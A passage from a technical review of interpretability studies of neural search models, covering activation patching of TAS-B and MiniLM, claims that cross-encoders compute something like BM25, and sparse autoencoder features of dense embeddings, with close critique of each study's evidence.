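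The largest change affects the evidence for distinguishing early heads from middle heads. In the original version, patching the early heads at repeated words alone recovered more than 75% of the score, while no single class of word recovered half of it for the middle heads. In the corrected version, head 0.9 raises the score through the injected word and head 1.6 through the copies already present. Patching head 2.3 at those existing copies lowers the score, while patching head 3.8 at either the existing copies or the classification token raises it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that patching now shows the distinction between early and middle heads less clearly, and they base it on attention patterns. These are weaker evidence because they don't show what a head passes on.

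### Two reproductions

Two groups repeated the experiments in 2025, and Roxana Petcu of the University of Amsterdam was an author in both. The table compares each study's findings for individual heads.

| Test | Chen and colleagues | Savolainen and colleagues | Van Marken and Petcu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word added at the end, most relevant documents | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 raise the score | the same four heads | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 |
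| Word added at the beginning, most relevant documents | not reported | all effects near zero, three of the four heads lowest | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 lower the score |
| Spanish and Chinese | not tested | no head stands out | not tested |

Savolainen and colleagues reused the original dataset, so their agreement on all four heads shows that the result is repeatable but does not independently confirm it. Van Marken and Petcu corrected the misplaced filler, an error separate from the plotting bug, and head 3.8 dropped out. With the filler in the right place, the injected word also became more important than the copies already in the document. This makes sense because, if the filler stood earlier in the baseline document than the injected word did in its partner, every word in between would shift by a position, and a patch at the original "snowfall" would no longer have compared the same word in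 both documents.

The second row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that these heads count words. An extra "snowfall" raises the count by one wherever it appears, so a head that passed on the count should raise the score in both cases. But the same heads raise the score when the extra word comes last, and either have no effect on the score or lower it when the word comes first. They may well respond to repetition, but their response depends on the arrangement of the copies, and neither reproduction explains how.

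Savolainen and colleagues tested Spanish and Chinese using mMARCO, a multilingual version of MS MARCO. The path through the residual stream from the injected word to the classification token looked much as it had in English, though it was somewhat weaker in Spanish. They take this as evidence that the location of the term-frequency signal generalises across languages, but the evidence is modest because the design fixes both ends of that path in any language. No individual head had more than a very small effect, whether the injected word came first or last. They point out that TAS-B was pretrained in English, so it may never have developed clear attention patterns for other languages.

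Savolainen and colleagues also criticise the effect formula for assuming that the altered document always scores higher. Suppose that adding "snowfall" lowers a document's score from 60 to 58, and that patching one head lowers the original score from 60 to 59. The formula gives (59 − 60) / (58 − 60) = 0.5, the same value as for a head that recovers half of a gain. Averages over many documents then mix effects that raise the score with effects that lower it. Van Marken and Petcu found that about 8% of the pairs in the injection test violate TFC1 because the added query term lowers the score, even though the queries had been chosen for their large score changes.

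### Further repetitions and longer documents

Van Marken and Petcu then tested for saturation. They compared documents with K added copies of a query word to documents with K + 1, for K from 1 to 10. The share of pairs in which the extra copy lowered the score rose from about 8% to 39%. In BM25, an extra copy never lowers the score when the documents are the same length and the word has a positive IDF. However, a document that ends in ten copies of "snowfall" is unlike anything in the training data, so these drops may be weak evidence about how the retriever scores ordinary text.

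Van Marken and Petcu dropped the violating pairs and patched the heads on the rest. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 again had a mostly positive influence. Two new heads, 1.0 and 1.9, had a strong negative influence in both the most and the least relevant documents. For K up to 5, the average size of the effect in the most relevant documents followed a logarithmic curve, which for heads 1.0 and 1.9 was 6.47 × log(K) + 0.67 (R² = 0.98). They conclude that these heads behave in line with saturation.

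The curve is doubtful evidence for that. The score difference in the formula's denominator shrinks as K grows, so a head that always shifted the score by the same amount would seem to have a growing effect. If the values are ordinary effect ratios and the logarithm is natural, the curve reaches about 11 at K = 5, meaning the patch moves the score about eleven times as far as the extra word did. That suggests a very small denominator. Van Marken and Petcu mention numerical instability at higher K.

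Savolainen and colleagues looked for a signal of document length. They used the axiom LNC1, which holds that adding a word that isn't in the query should never raise a document's score. With their "guantanamo" documents, they found an effect only at the classification token in the later layers, and no head comparable to the original four. But filling half a document with "guantanamo" changes its subject as well as its length, and either change could lower its score for a snowfall query. Also, if the padding in the shorter version stayed masked during the patched run, nothing copied into those positions could have reached the rest of the document, so those positions would show no effect in any case.

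All of these results concern one small model and mostly one set of 100 queries. Vast and colleagues say this line of work has overlooked whether findings generalise to other models and datasets. One experiment suggests that the choice of queries matters. To demonstrate their MechIR software, Parry, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from the TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020 test collections, in proportions based on their relevance grades. They added either a random query word or the rarest one and patched the heads of a dense retriever. No single head had a strong effect. The effects were spread over many heads, and in the later layers the heads involved differed between random and rare words. In the earlier layers, the added words often lowered the score. Parry and colleagues find the spread across heads fairly intuitive for a model in which query and document words never interact. They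 leave open whether the lower scores in the earlier layers come from matching or from the word's position.

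## Does a cross-encoder compute something like BM25?

In a cross-encoder, unlike in TAS-B, an attention head at the query word "snowfall" can attend directly to "snowfall" in the document. A cross-encoder is therefore more likely than TAS-B to contain a word-matching mechanism like BM25's, if any neural ranker does.

Earlier studies supplied parts of this hypothesis. In 2020, Zhan and colleagues proposed that MonoBERT, an early BERT-based cross-encoder, first processes the query and document separately, then lets them interact, and finally computes a score. Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that MonoBERT matches related words as well as identical ones, and that its classification token gathers relevance information only in the very last layers. Choi and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT's embeddings correlate with IDF. It remained unclear whether any model weights its matches by IDF,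 as BM25 does.

Lu and colleagues claim that MiniLM computes something like BM25. MiniLM is a small relative of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained for ranking on MS MARCO. They released the first version of their work in February 2025 and the final version, *Pathway to Relevance*, that November. The main figures are the same in both, but the final version changes some of the supporting figures and adds several experiments.

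### An axiom for each part of the formula

Lu and colleagues started from the 10,000 query-document pairs of the TAS-B study and altered the documents to suit one retrieval axiom at a time. Each axiom corresponds to a part of BM25.

| Axiom | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | More occurrences of a query word raise the score | Append "Quebec" to "Quebec is a small city in Canada." |
| STMC1 | Words similar in meaning to a query word raise the score | Append "Toronto" to the same sentence |
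| TFC2 | Each further occurrence adds less | In five sentences about Quebec, replace "It" with "Quebec" one sentence at a time |
| LNC1 | Irrelevant text lowers the score | Append one to five sentences on other subjects |
| TDC | Rarer query words count for more | Edit the word's embedding |

TDC needs a different kind of test because a word's rarity depends on the whole collection, and editing a single document can't change it.

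For STMC1, GPT-4o proposed 20 candidates, and the researchers appended the one whose embedding was closest to the query word's. Toronto is not a synonym for Quebec, and a page that mentions Toronto is no more useful to someone searching for Quebec, so this tests for association more than for meaning. Choosing the word by its embedding also makes a response more likely if the mechanism compares embeddings.

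### Backward from the score

Lu and colleagues applied path patching to 2,000 random pairs, starting with the heads that act directly on the score. Four heads in layer 10 stood out: 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10. The same four stood out for both exact and related words. Across all heads, the effects in the two tests correlated at 0.99, although they were larger for the exact word.

These "relevance scoring heads" carry information from the query words to the classification token, so by layer 10 the query words must already contain the result of the comparison with the document. Head 10.1 attends mostly to the rarest query words, and heads 10.4 and 10.7 to fairly rare ones. Lu and colleagues interpret head 10.10 as covering the common ones. *Pathway to Relevance* reports an average correlation of 0.67 between attention and IDF. Its first version listed the heads separately, at 0.88, 0.78, 0.80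 and 0.21. The 0.21 for head 10.10 is weak but still positive, so that head may spread its attention more evenly rather than favor common words.

The next round of patching traced what these heads copy to two groups of heads. In heads 8.10 and 9.11, every query word attends mainly to the one or two rarest words in the query. These heads appear to pass evidence about "snowfall" on to "average", where the scoring heads can also pick it up. BM25 has no comparable step, because it scores each query word independently and adds up the scores.

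The other group contains thirteen "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8, including 4.9, 7.9 and 8.8. In these heads, a word attends most strongly to copies of itself and more weakly to related words. In the query "Where is Wellesley", for example, "Wellesley" attends strongly to the same word in the document and weakly to "college". Lu and colleagues add up the attention from a query word to all document words and call the total its soft term frequency, because a related word counts as a fraction of an occurrence. In the matching heads, the attention between two words had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of their embeddings, compared with 0.13 in the other heads.

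This earlier processing overlaps less for exact and related words than the paper's first version suggested. That version reported a correlation of 1.0 between the patching effects for exact and related words on the scoring heads, while the final version reports 0.83.

In the last round, the word embeddings had the largest direct influence on the matching heads, and earlier attention and MLP layers had very little. Lu and colleagues conclude that the matching signal originates in these heads.

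Lu and colleagues then replaced the output of all thirteen heads with its average. The mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, and that of documents with an extra related word fell from −2.0 to −4.6. If both sets extend the same documents, the exact word raised the score by about seven points more than the related word before the ablation and by only 0.2 points more after it, so nearly all of its advantage depends on these heads. However, they report no ablation of thirteen other heads for comparison, and ablating 9% of a model's heads might lower its scores whichever heads are chosen.

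### Saturation and length

In the TFC2 test, attention to the repeated word rose sharply at its first occurrence and then levelled off in most matching heads. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of BM25's saturation, but softmax attention produces the same curve by itself. Suppose that a query word gives each of f copies the weight w before normalisation, and that everything else in the input has a total weight of R. The copies then receive this share of the attention:

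f × w / (f × w + R) = f / (f + R / w)

BM25's term-frequency component has the same form, apart from a constant factor, with k1 × (1 − b + b × length / average length) in place of R / w. Any head that attends to copies of a word should therefore show some saturation. This makes a BM25-like computation easier for a transformer to implement, but saturation is poor evidence that training on search data produced such a computation.

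The formula also predicts that a longer document should leave less attention for the matching word, because each irrelevant word adds to R. In the main text of *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu and colleagues write that attention fell as they added irrelevant sentences. But in the appendix, as in the paper's first version, they report that attention rose for all document words, matching or not, while the relevance score fell. They suggest that the model separates the mixed signals later. If the appendix is correct, the matching heads do not apply BM25's length penalty, and it is still unknown which part of the network does.

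### IDF along one direction of the embeddings

MiniLM's embedding matrix W covers 30,522 tokens. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple components, in order of strength:

W = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + ...

Each v is a direction in the embedding space. The matching u has one entry per token, which determines how far that token's embedding extends along v, and σ is the strength of the whole component. If u1 has an entry of 0.02 for "snowfall" and 0.10 for "average", the embedding of "average" extends five times as far along v1.

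Lu and colleagues compared the entries of u1 with the tokens' IDF values in MS MARCO and found a correlation of −0.71. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing both u1 and v1 leaves their product unchanged. A linear fit would account for about half of the variation (0.71² ≈ 0.5), so the strongest direction in the embeddings tracks rarity fairly well but does not match IDF exactly.

To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited it. For the query "computer science department number", they built one document that repeats "computer" and another that repeats "science", then rescaled the entry for "computer" in u1 by factors of up to 40. Raising the word's implied IDF increased the score of the "computer" document by more than that of the "science" document, and lowering it had the opposite effect, apart from small reversals at some factors. *Pathway to Relevance* also reports that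 head 10.1's attention from the classification token to "computer" followed nearly the same curve.

The experiment shows that the direction affects the score, which Choi and colleagues' correlation could not show. The evidence that it works as an IDF weight is less direct. The edit changes the word's embedding in both the query and the document, so it may alter how strongly the two copies match as well as how much the match counts. Large factors also push the embedding far outside its normal range. In BM25, changing the IDF of "computer" would not change the score of the "science" document.

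In the final version, Lu and colleagues checked whether the matching heads already weight their output by rarity, which would make a separate IDF step redundant. The entries of u1 correlated with the heads' matching scores at only 0.14, and path patching from the matching heads to the queries of the scoring heads hardly changed the score. Rarity probably reaches the scoring heads through the embeddings, which remain in the residual stream at each query word. Patching the path from the embeddings to those heads' keys would test this directly.

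In the final version, Lu and colleagues also tested the edit as a safety measure. They inserted obscene words into documents and collected 17,537 cases in which this significantly raised the relevance score. Reducing the weight of the inserted word moved the altered document below the clean one in 80.4% of these cases. Even with a factor of 1,200, ranking quality fell by only 1.39%. But a factor that large must outweigh everything else in the word's embedding, so the edit may work by making the word unrecognisable to the model rather than by making it seem common.

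A second trial used a collection of nutrition documents. Adjusting the embeddings to that collection's IDF values before fine-tuning the whole model gave the best result at the top of the ranking. The trial covered only this collection, with three random seeds, and Lu and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

### Rebuilding the score

If the circuit is right, its parts should be enough to predict the model's scores. Lu and colleagues tested this with a linear regression. For each query word q, the regression has three kinds of input:

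- the word's rarity, −u1(q)
- its matching score, M(q)
- their product, −u1(q) × M(q)

The matching score M(q) is a weighted sum, over the thirteen matching heads, of each head's total attention from q to the document. The product corresponds to IDF times term frequency in BM25. The regression then finds the coefficients that best predict the cross-encoder's score.

The first test used the original MS MARCO data, with queries of up to five tokens. The second used 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 other collections. The last row of the table gives nDCG@10, which measures how well the ranking of the top ten results matches human relevance judgements, giving more weight to relevant documents near the top.

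| Measure | Reconstruction | BM25 | Random inputs | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores, first dataset | 0.82 | 0.42 | not reported | |
| The same, median over the 12-collection data | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | |
| Correlation of rankings, median over the 12-collection data | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 | |
| Mean nDCG@10 on the 12-collection data | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

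A correlation of 0.82 means that the formula accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the held-out scores, compared with 18% for BM25. That is a lot for thirteen heads and one direction in the embeddings, and makes it hard to dismiss the circuit as a side effect of the patching experiments.

The comparison with BM25 is uneven, however, because Lu and colleagues fitted the regression to the cross-encoder's scores, whereas BM25 had only its two constants to adjust. A fairer baseline would be a regression on exact word counts and true IDF values with the same number of coefficients. If each head has its own weight, both alone and in the product, every query word needs 1 + 13 + 13 = 27 coefficients, or 135 for a five-word query. The coefficients also depend on the word's position in the query, whereas BM25 treats every position alike.

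Because Lu and colleagues refitted the coefficients for the 12 collections, the second test shows that the same inputs remain informative in new domains, but not that one fixed formula works across them. (They describe 19 groups of queries by length but 22 regressions, and don't explain the difference.)

The formula resembles BM25 because it multiplies matching scores by IDF, but Lu and colleagues report no regression without this product. A formula that only adds rarity and matching scores might do nearly as well. If so, the data could not show whether the model multiplies each match by IDF or gives rare words a fixed bonus. The IDF edit doesn't settle this either, because both kinds of model would respond to it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may implement another term-matching formula, such as TF-IDF, which multiplies term frequency by IDF without BM25's corrections.

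The regression's inputs also come from the model's own activations. Attention in head 8.8 depends on the residual stream after eight layers, which the MLPs in those layers have helped to shape. Lu and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs, so some of what the regression attributes to matching may come from them. They list MLPs, other attention heads, non-linear effects and knowledge from pretraining as possible sources of the variance that the formula misses.

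The ranking results are the weakest part of the validation. The reported 88.4% alignment between the reconstruction and the cross-encoder is a ratio of their nDCG@10 scores, roughly 0.45 divided by 0.51. By the same measure, a regression on random inputs reaches 69%. BM25 reaches 103% because its mean nDCG@10 on these candidates was slightly higher than the cross-encoder's. BM25 had selected the ten candidates for each query, so reranking could change only their order, and on average it brought no improvement. The data may therefore contain little of what makes cross-encoders better than BM25 in other settings, and a formula that fits these scores could leave it out.

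### Three models in and out of domain

Vast and colleagues analysed the same MiniLM model together with MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large, which helps to separate the effects of depth and pretraining. MiniLM and MonoBERT-base have 12 layers, and MonoBERT-large has 24. In pretraining, MiniLM learned to imitate the attention patterns of a larger model, while both MonoBERT models learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. The test data came from four collections based on MS MARCO and six others, from fields including finance, biomedicine and news.

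To rank heads and neurons, they applied integrated gradients to triples of a query, a relevant passage and a non-relevant one, so that a component ranks highly if it helps tell the passages apart. They also used the information bottleneck method, training masks to block as much attention as possible while preserving the model's predictions. In a third set of experiments, they set attention between chosen parts of the input to zero, from the first layer up to a given layer.

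All three models showed a similar sequence. In the early and middle layers, information moves within and between the query and the document. It then collects in the query words and, in the last few layers, moves to the classification token. This partly contradicts Zhan and colleagues' hypothesis, because information moves between the two texts in the same layers that build up each text's own context. It also moves in both directions, although Zhan and colleagues had questioned the importance of transfers from query to document.

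For MiniLM, the sequence fits the circuit closely. Information collects in the query words most clearly in layers 8 and 9, which contain the two heads that redistribute information among those words. Cutting off the classification token from the rest of the input did little damage until the cut reached the last few layers, as expected if the scoring heads are in layer 10. Eight of the ten highest-ranked heads are among Lu and colleagues' thirteen matching heads, whereas ten heads chosen at random would include about one. The two methods therefore agree on which heads matter, but both studies used the same trained model, so this agreement can't show that other cross-encoders contain the same circuit.

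### Two kinds of matching

Vast and colleagues looked for matching heads by comparing attention on relevant and non-relevant passages. For each query word, they took its highest attention weight on any document word. A head that detects matches should have higher maximum weights on relevant passages and concentrate its attention on fewer words. They then measured how much of the attention between query and document went to identical tokens.

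Vast and colleagues found two stages of matching. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM, 3.0 and 4.3 in MonoBERT-base, and 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large attend to identical tokens. Other heads, usually in later layers, respond to relevant passages without favouring identical tokens, such as 9.2 in MiniLM and 17.9 in MonoBERT-large. They interpret these as semantic matching heads, which compare words using representations already shaped by the surrounding text. The method somewhat underestimates lexical matching, because "snowfall" and "snowfalls" can count as different tokens.

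In Lu and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, the same heads find both exact and related words, and they work mainly from the embeddings. The difference probably comes from the test material. A related word chosen for its embedding and appended to a document gives later heads little context to use, whereas real relevant passages contain paraphrases that only make sense in context. The "semantic" in "semantic BM25" therefore covers associations between individual words, and the circuit may miss matches that depend on whole phrases.

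Vast and colleagues compared relevant passages with random ones and with "hard negatives", passages that a search system retrieved but human assessors judged non-relevant. The contrast between relevant and non-relevant passages was smaller with hard negatives in all three models. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM still stood out fairly clearly, but the two leading heads in MonoBERT-large did not, which suggests that they responded to shared vocabulary even in non-relevant passages. MiniLM also relied on much the same components in every domain, while the most important components of the MonoBERT models varied from one outside collection to another.

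The models also differed in the last stage. Vast and colleagues tested where activations distinguish relevant from non-relevant passages, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates labelled groups. In MiniLM, the separation improved from layer to layer at the query and document words as well as at the classification token. In MonoBERT-large, it improved steadily only at the classification token. MonoBERT-base was similar, but also showed some improvement in the MLP outputs at the query and document words. They infer that MiniLM works out relevance at the individual words and then passes on a nearly finished result, while MonoBERT-large gathers raw signals in the classification token and refines them there.

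This analysis gives evidence of where information is present, but it can't show that the model uses the information there. If the inference is right, though, a linear formula based on attention from the query words should fit MonoBERT-large less well than MiniLM. Vast and colleagues cite the reconstruction of MiniLM's scores to support their account, but they do not repeat it for the other two models.

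### Evidence against relevance

BM25 starts at zero and adds to a document's score for each match. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM may do the reverse and treat a document as relevant unless it finds signs of non-relevance. If so, the analogy with BM25 needs an important correction.

Vast and colleagues came to this idea through an ablation that should have destroyed MiniLM's ranking. In every layer, they blocked the classification token from receiving information from other tokens, yet the model kept about 80% of its performance. They acknowledge that information leaks through this ablation. The classification token's attention weights add up to one, so if other tokens receive 0.7 of the attention, it keeps 0.3 for itself. The ablation removes the 0.7 but leaves the 0.3 unchanged, and that 0.3 still reflects how much attention the other tokens received.

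They next blocked all attention except the classification token's attention to itself, and increased that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (a correlation of 0.92), but neither MonoBERT model showed a steady rise. A version of MiniLM trained on harder negatives predicted "relevant" at every weight. The experiment used only one query and one unrelated document, and blocking all other attention took the network far from its normal operation.

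The attention patterns provide separate evidence, drawn from many more passages. Heads 3.8 and 9.9 in MiniLM have more query-document attention when the passage is not relevant, and they concentrate it on a few non-identical tokens. Attention from query words to the document behaves similarly in heads 9.10 and 10.11. These patterns appeared in every domain, but they don't show whether the heads lower the score.

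In Lu and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, removing the matching heads lowered the average score of documents with an extra query word by more than nine points, so matches evidently do raise MiniLM's score. Both findings could hold if later heads respond to query words that the matching heads could not match. None of the four heads that Vast and colleagues identified is in Lu and colleagues' circuit, possibly because of how the patching experiments were designed. Lu and colleagues patched in the effect of an added matching word, and the first version of their paper describes the matching heads as those with positive effects. This search could easily miss a head that penalises mismatches. Ablating heads 3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 on non-relevant passages would directly test whether they detect non-relevance. If they do, the scores should rise.

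## What do the features inside a document embedding represent?

A dense retriever such as TAS-B represents a document as a single vector and uses no other information about the document to score its relevance. Patching can locate attention heads that push the vector towards a query, but it doesn't show what information about the document the finished vector contains. To find out, researchers have tried to break the vector into parts that a person can name.

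### Why a single dimension is hard to read

Park, Kim and Ko (2025) point out in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* that rotating all query and document vectors by the same rotation R leaves every score unchanged, because (Rq) · (Rd) = q · d. Training on such scores therefore gives a model no particular reason to align a concept with a single entry of the vector. This is a reason to expect little from the simplest approach to interpreting an embedding, which is to find the documents with the highest values in one entry and look for what they share.

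*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) draws on superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Only a few concepts apply to any one text, so a network can store many concepts in overlapping directions without much interference. Each concept is then spread over many entries of the embedding, and each entry contributes to many concepts.

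Park and colleagues tested how interpretable individual entries are in SimLM, a dense retriever with 768 entries per vector. They gave a language model the nine passages that most strongly activated an entry, plus one random passage that didn't activate it, and asked for the odd one out. The language model was right 46% of the time for single entries and 86% for the features described below, compared with 10% for guessing. So single entries carry some meaning, but they are much harder to interpret than the features.

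An earlier approach used the tokens of BERT's vocabulary as a set of directions that already had names. *What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel et al., 2022) showed that the vectors of dense retrievers can be projected onto this vocabulary, as in the logit lens, even though fine-tuning for retrieval includes no word prediction. The approach is limited because the vocabulary is fixed. A concept like "surplus value" has no token of its own, so it can only appear as a set of related words.

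### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions. In the version that Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, use, an embedding x passes through two steps:

h = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc computes one number for each feature. The TopK rule keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, plus a constant vector b_dec. These columns, one direction per feature, form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², over millions of embeddings.

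For SimLM, Park and colleagues learned a dictionary of 24,576 features and allowed an average of 32 to 128 to be active per text. Training does not specify what a feature should mean. Afterwards, a language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short description of it.

When the same dictionary of features describes a query embedding and a document embedding, their dot product is a sum of contributions from those features. In this invented example for the query "average snowfall nyc", the feature directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

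| Feature | Query | Document | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and winter weather | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| New York City | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Averages | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units of length | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The score is 18, and two thirds of it comes from "snow". In a real dictionary, 24,576 directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so features that the query and document don't share can also affect the score. For example, if "averages" and "units of length" had a dot product of 0.3, they would add 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The constant vector also contributes, and its product with the document's features raises some documents' scores relative to others, whatever the query. The reconstruction also misses part of the original embedding. For these reasons, a list of shared features explains only an approximation of the score, and we need to know how good the approximation is.

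### Retrieval before and after

A small reconstruction error can still do a lot of damage if it falls in a direction that matters for ranking. Kang and colleagues therefore added a second loss. For each query, they take 16 documents that the original embeddings treat as relevant and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. They penalise the autoencoder when the reconstructed embeddings produce a different distribution:

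loss = Σ P(q, d) × log(P(q, d) / P(q̂, d̂))

This loss uses the retriever's own scores as targets, not human judgements, so it rewards fidelity to the model. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) also combines reconstruction with a retrieval objective, for medical text.

The table compares search using the original embeddings, reconstructed embeddings, and the features alone. The figures from Kang and colleagues and from Park and colleagues are for 128 active features per text. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first relevant result. BEIR is a collection of search tasks from different fields, and Kang and colleagues used a selection of them.

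| Study | Retriever, data and measure | Original | Reconstructed | Features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | BGE, MS MARCO, MRR | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE, BEIR, MRR | 0.370 | 0.341 | 0.298 |
| Park and colleagues | SimLM, MS MARCO, MRR | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.368 |
| Park and colleagues | TAS-B, TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | 0.721 | 0.626 | not reported |

Kang and colleagues report a smaller drop in retrieval performance on MS MARCO than Park and colleagues, but they study a different retriever. A cleaner comparison comes from Kang and colleagues' own results, where search with the features alone reached an MRR of 0.331 with the added loss and 0.276 without it.

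Using more active features makes the reconstructed embedding more faithful but the features harder to interpret. When Park and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, SimLM's MRR after reconstruction rose from 0.328 to 0.371, but accuracy on the odd-one-out test fell from 86% to 76%. They wrote their descriptions for the 32-feature version, which had the most readable features and the least faithful reconstruction.

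### Features as search terms

The "features alone" column for SimLM comes from a search method that treats each feature as a word. Park and colleagues put the features into an inverted index, the structure keyword search engines use, and score them with a version of BM25 that replaces term frequency with activation strength. This makes the embedding discrete and shrinks the index from 26 GB to 1.27 GB.

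Retrieval with the features also avoids some failures of word matching. For 988 of 6,980 test queries, ordinary BM25 did not find the relevant passage in its top 1,000 results. On these queries, the features reached an MRR of 0.143, compared with 0.185 for SimLM. In one case, the query contains "womb" and the passage contains "uterus", and the two share a feature described as "Uterine anatomy and health significance."

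Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, go further and claim that dense retrievers already contain a vocabulary suited to BM25. They train a standard autoencoder on ordinary web text, with no retrieval loss. It has 32,768 features, 16 of which are active per token. They sum each feature's activations over the document and use the square root of that sum as the term frequency in BM25.

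| Retriever | Own scoring, nDCG@10 on BEIR | BM25 over features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, one vector per text | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic, one vector per text | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without retrieval training | not reported | 0.245 |

Ordinary BM25 scores 0.419, so the features clearly carry more information than word identity. The BERT result suggests that much of this extra information comes from retrieval training. The small gain for Nomic depends on tuning BM25 for each dataset. With default settings, the features average 0.527 on 14 of the 15 datasets, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scores.

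Clavié and colleagues attribute the features' fit with BM25 to how their frequencies are distributed. As with words in natural language, a few features are extremely common and most are rare, so IDF can give the rare ones more weight. On five datasets, BM25 over Nomic's features averaged 0.582, compared with 0.381 for a plain dot product. For SPLADE, a model trained to assign weights to vocabulary words, the dot product did better, averaging 0.568 compared with 0.455 for BM25.

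But Clavié and colleagues extract these features from the final state of every token, before a single-vector retriever pools those states into the document vector. The difference matters most on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to defeat single-vector search. Contriever found under 3% of the relevant documents in its top 20, while BM25 over its token features found 51%. The token states therefore contained information that was missing from the pooled vector or not reflected in its score. The researchers apply the BM25 formula themselves, so this result, unlike the analysis of MiniLM, is not evidence that the network computes anything like BM25.

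### How good are the labels?

Park and colleagues gave six graduate students the descriptions and strengths of a passage's features and asked them to pick out the passage from a set of ten. The students were right 94% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

In a second, harder task, the students saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Park and colleagues don't report the natural baseline, how well people do without the features. But in one condition, SimLM had retrieved an irrelevant passage and missed the relevant one, so judging by relevance would have given the wrong answer, and the students were still 92% accurate. They must have used the features, although they may have compared the activation values more than the descriptions.

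Other checks rely on language models. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. One model labelled each feature, and another used the label to predict which unseen abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy, but only 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. For Latent Terms, Gemini 3 Pro sorted the features into types and found that about a third respond to a particular word, a tenth to a narrow concept and most of the others to a broad topic. Clavié and colleagues reviewed 500 of these judgements and agreed with all of them, but they were checking each feature's type, not whether a description predicts its activations.

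Individual labels can be odd. Kang and colleagues list the strongest features of a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, and one is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The feature seems to respond to two senses of "court", or else the labelling method has merged them.

Labels are more often too broad, a problem Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to fix in *Xetrieval*. For a query about Marx's theory of profit and a passage on surplus value, a standard autoencoder found two shared features, one about explaining economic theory and the other about explaining concepts in general. Cai and colleagues had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document. They then trained small networks to predict the embeddings of those texts from the document's own embedding. With these predicted embeddings added, the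 shared features included "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

That explanation is easier to read, but the feature was inactive in the original document embedding and appeared only in the predicted views. It might therefore describe what the passage implies but not what the retriever scored. Cai and colleagues needed an intervention to connect the two.

### Changing a feature to change the ranking

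Steering means raising or lowering a feature and running the search again. O'Neill and colleagues note that this is equivalent to adding a multiple of the feature's direction w to the embedding. If they add δw to a query, each document's dot product changes by

δ × (w · d)

Documents whose embeddings have a large component along w move up relative to the others, so the ranking will almost certainly change. The useful test of the label is whether the documents that rise fit it.

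To test this, O'Neill and colleagues took 50 queries from each of their two fields, removed one feature from each query and strengthened another. A language model compared the search results for the original and altered queries and tried to pick out the changed features from five options. When the altered query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model was right about 20% more often than when another language model had reworded the query to make the same change.

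For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", Kang and colleagues strengthened a feature about employment and salaries, which raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Strengthening a feature about growth and learning raised the number of documents on that topic from three to five. For a query about rehabilitation, strengthening a feature labelled "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance" did not change the number of matching documents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) similarly reports that readable features in language models aren't reliably the useful ones for steering.

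Kang and colleagues also raised MRR to a perfect 1.0 by changing document embeddings. But they strengthened the query's top feature only in documents they already knew to be relevant, so the result shows that the feature strongly affects ranking, not that changing it improves search. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features on 30% of the queries and testing on the rest. Suppressing the chosen features hurt retrieval on most of the seven datasets, while amplifying them maintained or improved it, with tweets as the exception.

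To test individual explanations, they edited the original document embedding and recomputed its cosine similarity with the query. Removing the part that lies along the directions of features shared with the query lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and keeping only that part raised it. Removing features that the query didn't share raised the similarity on average.

Some of this is expected because cosine similarity divides by the vector's length, so deleting anything unrelated to the query raises the score. The comparison with the standard autoencoder is more informative, since Xetrieval's features had larger effects with the same number of features per pair. But Xetrieval could select its strongest features from all the features it found, while the baseline used every shared feature it had.

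### The vector and the computation behind it

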